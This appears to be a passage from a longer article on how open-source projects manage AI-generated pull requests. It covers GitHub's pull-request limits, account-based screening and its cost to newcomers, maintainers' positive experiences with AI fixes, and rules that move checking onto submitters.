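Maintainers quoted in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* welcome the limits. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says they have made the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says they keep the number of pull requests from enthusiastic users manageable. GitHub chose these quotations to promote its own feature, and it gives no figures for review times or queues before and after the limits were introduced.

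The limits would probably have stopped only a minority of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors, so allowing each author only one would have stopped 712 (40%). The real effect would be smaller, because the limit applies to each project or organisation separately and a contributor can open another pull request as soon as a maintainer closes the first. GitHub acknowledges that the limit doesn't stop people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects, and it is looking for ways to catch them.

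### What do the rules cost newcomers?

A limit on open pull requests is fairly gentle on newcomers, since somebody with one good fix can still submit it. Rules based on a person's account are harsher. In transformers, a bot flags pull requests for reasons such as a new GitHub account or an unusual number of copied projects within 24 hours. Maintainers in the study cited the author's profile 82 times, and bots did so 12 times. Some of these authors had opened many pull requests within a short time, which is a reasonable warning sign, but genuine beginners also have new accounts.

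GitHub plans to exempt contributors from the limit automatically if they meet criteria such as having an old enough account or a merged pull request in the project. This would save maintainers from having to keep a list of trusted people, but it would give established contributors another advantage. A few projects go further and require an existing member to vouch for each new contributor.

Robles and German found in *You can contribute if you* (2026) that project policies also aim to preserve ways for newcomers to learn. For example, LLVM forbids AI fixes for issues marked "good first issue" because these issues are rarely urgent and exist mainly to help beginners get to know the code.

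Nobody knows how many good fixes projects reject because of their account rules. An earlier analysis of 294 projects, which Raskin and colleagues cite, found that merge rates for one-time contributors fell relative to those for other contributors. Maintainers may have become more suspicious of strangers, or strangers' pull requests may have become worse. A project could estimate how many good fixes it rejects by reviewing a random sample of the pull requests it closed because of the author's account.

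### Maintainers who welcome AI contributions

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for displaying command-line programs, and estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. Early AI fixes, which he mostly found in other people's copies of the project, hid symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, AI fixes have come much closer to what he wants. People who once sent a complaint now send a detailed pull request, and even an imperfect one shows him that a real user has a problem.

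AI-made fixes still need work. Before reading a patch closely, the maintainer of one library has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and he says they often find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He pays for these reviews himself. If a contributor disappears, he sometimes finishes an important fix. This is one person's impression of one library, without counts of good and bad fixes, and a project with hundreds of pull requests a week might not be able to give each one this much attention.

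Linus Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest Linux kernel release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. The kernel's BPF subsystem, which runs small programs inside the kernel, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. At curl, Daniel Stenberg writes in *A human in control* (2026) that AI reviewers often find another problem or two in a complicated change after the human reviewers have no more objections.

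Edward Yang has helped many outside contributors get their changes into the machine-learning library PyTorch. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, published in April 2026, he advises maintainers to take over a pull request if the idea is sound and only routine changes remain. The maintainer has an AI agent make those changes, then merges the result without waiting for the original author. This avoids a common problem, where the author never answers a careful review, or answers weeks later when the maintainer has forgotten the details.

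Taking over a pull request reduces waiting, but the maintainer then has to check the agent's edits as well as the original patch. Yang also thinks a project that normally requires one maintainer's approval shouldn't require a second after a takeover. The maintainer who requested the agent's work would then be the only person checking it, which seems risky for anything beyond routine edits.

His advice for other pull requests is stricter. He says maintainers should close those they don't like with a short explanation, send unclear ones back to their authors, and give each stranger one chance. He admits this is hard on beginners, but points out that they can now ask an AI system to explain unfamiliar code.

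### Which rules move the checking to the submitter?

A rule that requires a runnable reproduction test shifts work to submitters, who have to build the program and trigger the fault. Some will discover that the bug doesn't exist or that their fix fails. Suppose that half of 100 proposals are correct, and that the rule stops half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the correct ones. The maintainer then receives 45 correct fixes and 25 wrong ones, so the chance that a proposal is correct rises from 50% to 64%. If one wrong fix in fifty gets past review and the other figures match the break-even example, the longest worthwhile review rises from 24.6 to 34.7 minutes. This doesn't count the time that the test saves the reviewer.

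The kernel's rule that submitters must say what they couldn't test also saves time, because the disclosure takes only one sentence and shows the maintainer where to start. But a dishonest or careless submitter can leave it out.

Rules that require contributors to review their own code are harder to enforce, because maintainers can't see whether the review happened. A contributor who does review the code may still miss a problem. In the Modular forum discussion *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, developers discuss a function for capitalising text in the programming language Mojo. The function handled non-English letters wrongly, and the contributor who had used AI to write it didn't know about an earlier discussion of those letters. He argued that he would have made the same mistake by hand, in an hour instead of five minutes, and that the maintainer would have had to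 review the code either way. He suggested having an AI system search earlier discussions before anyone writes code.

Holding contributors accountable works best when they care what the maintainers think of them. Corbet describes a newcomer who sent a large set of machine-generated documentation for the kernel and went silent as soon as reviewers asked questions. Requiring contributors to answer questions exposes people like this, but only after a reviewer has read the work and written the questions. A contributor can also paste the questions into a chatbot and send back its answers.

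Disclosing only that AI helped with a fix doesn't show whether the fix works, and it may bias reviewers against a good patch. It is more useful to write "AI wrote this fix and I ran the attached test on Linux but not on Windows," mainly because reviewers learn what was tested. Long descriptions are worse if AI wrote them too, which may be why typescript-eslint permits AI-written code but requires a person to write the description.

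It is still unclear how well any of these rules work. Hora and colleagues leave open whether contributors follow the policies they classified, and Raskin and colleagues call for research on whether projects' responses to slop are viable. None of the projects compared here has published review times or counts of wrong merges from before and after its rules took effect.

curl's experience with security reports comes closest to such a comparison. According to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*, the project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because of the growing number of slop reports. That was in early 2026, and by April the slop had stopped. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI systems were also getting better at finding real flaws, so the timing doesn't show which change made the difference.
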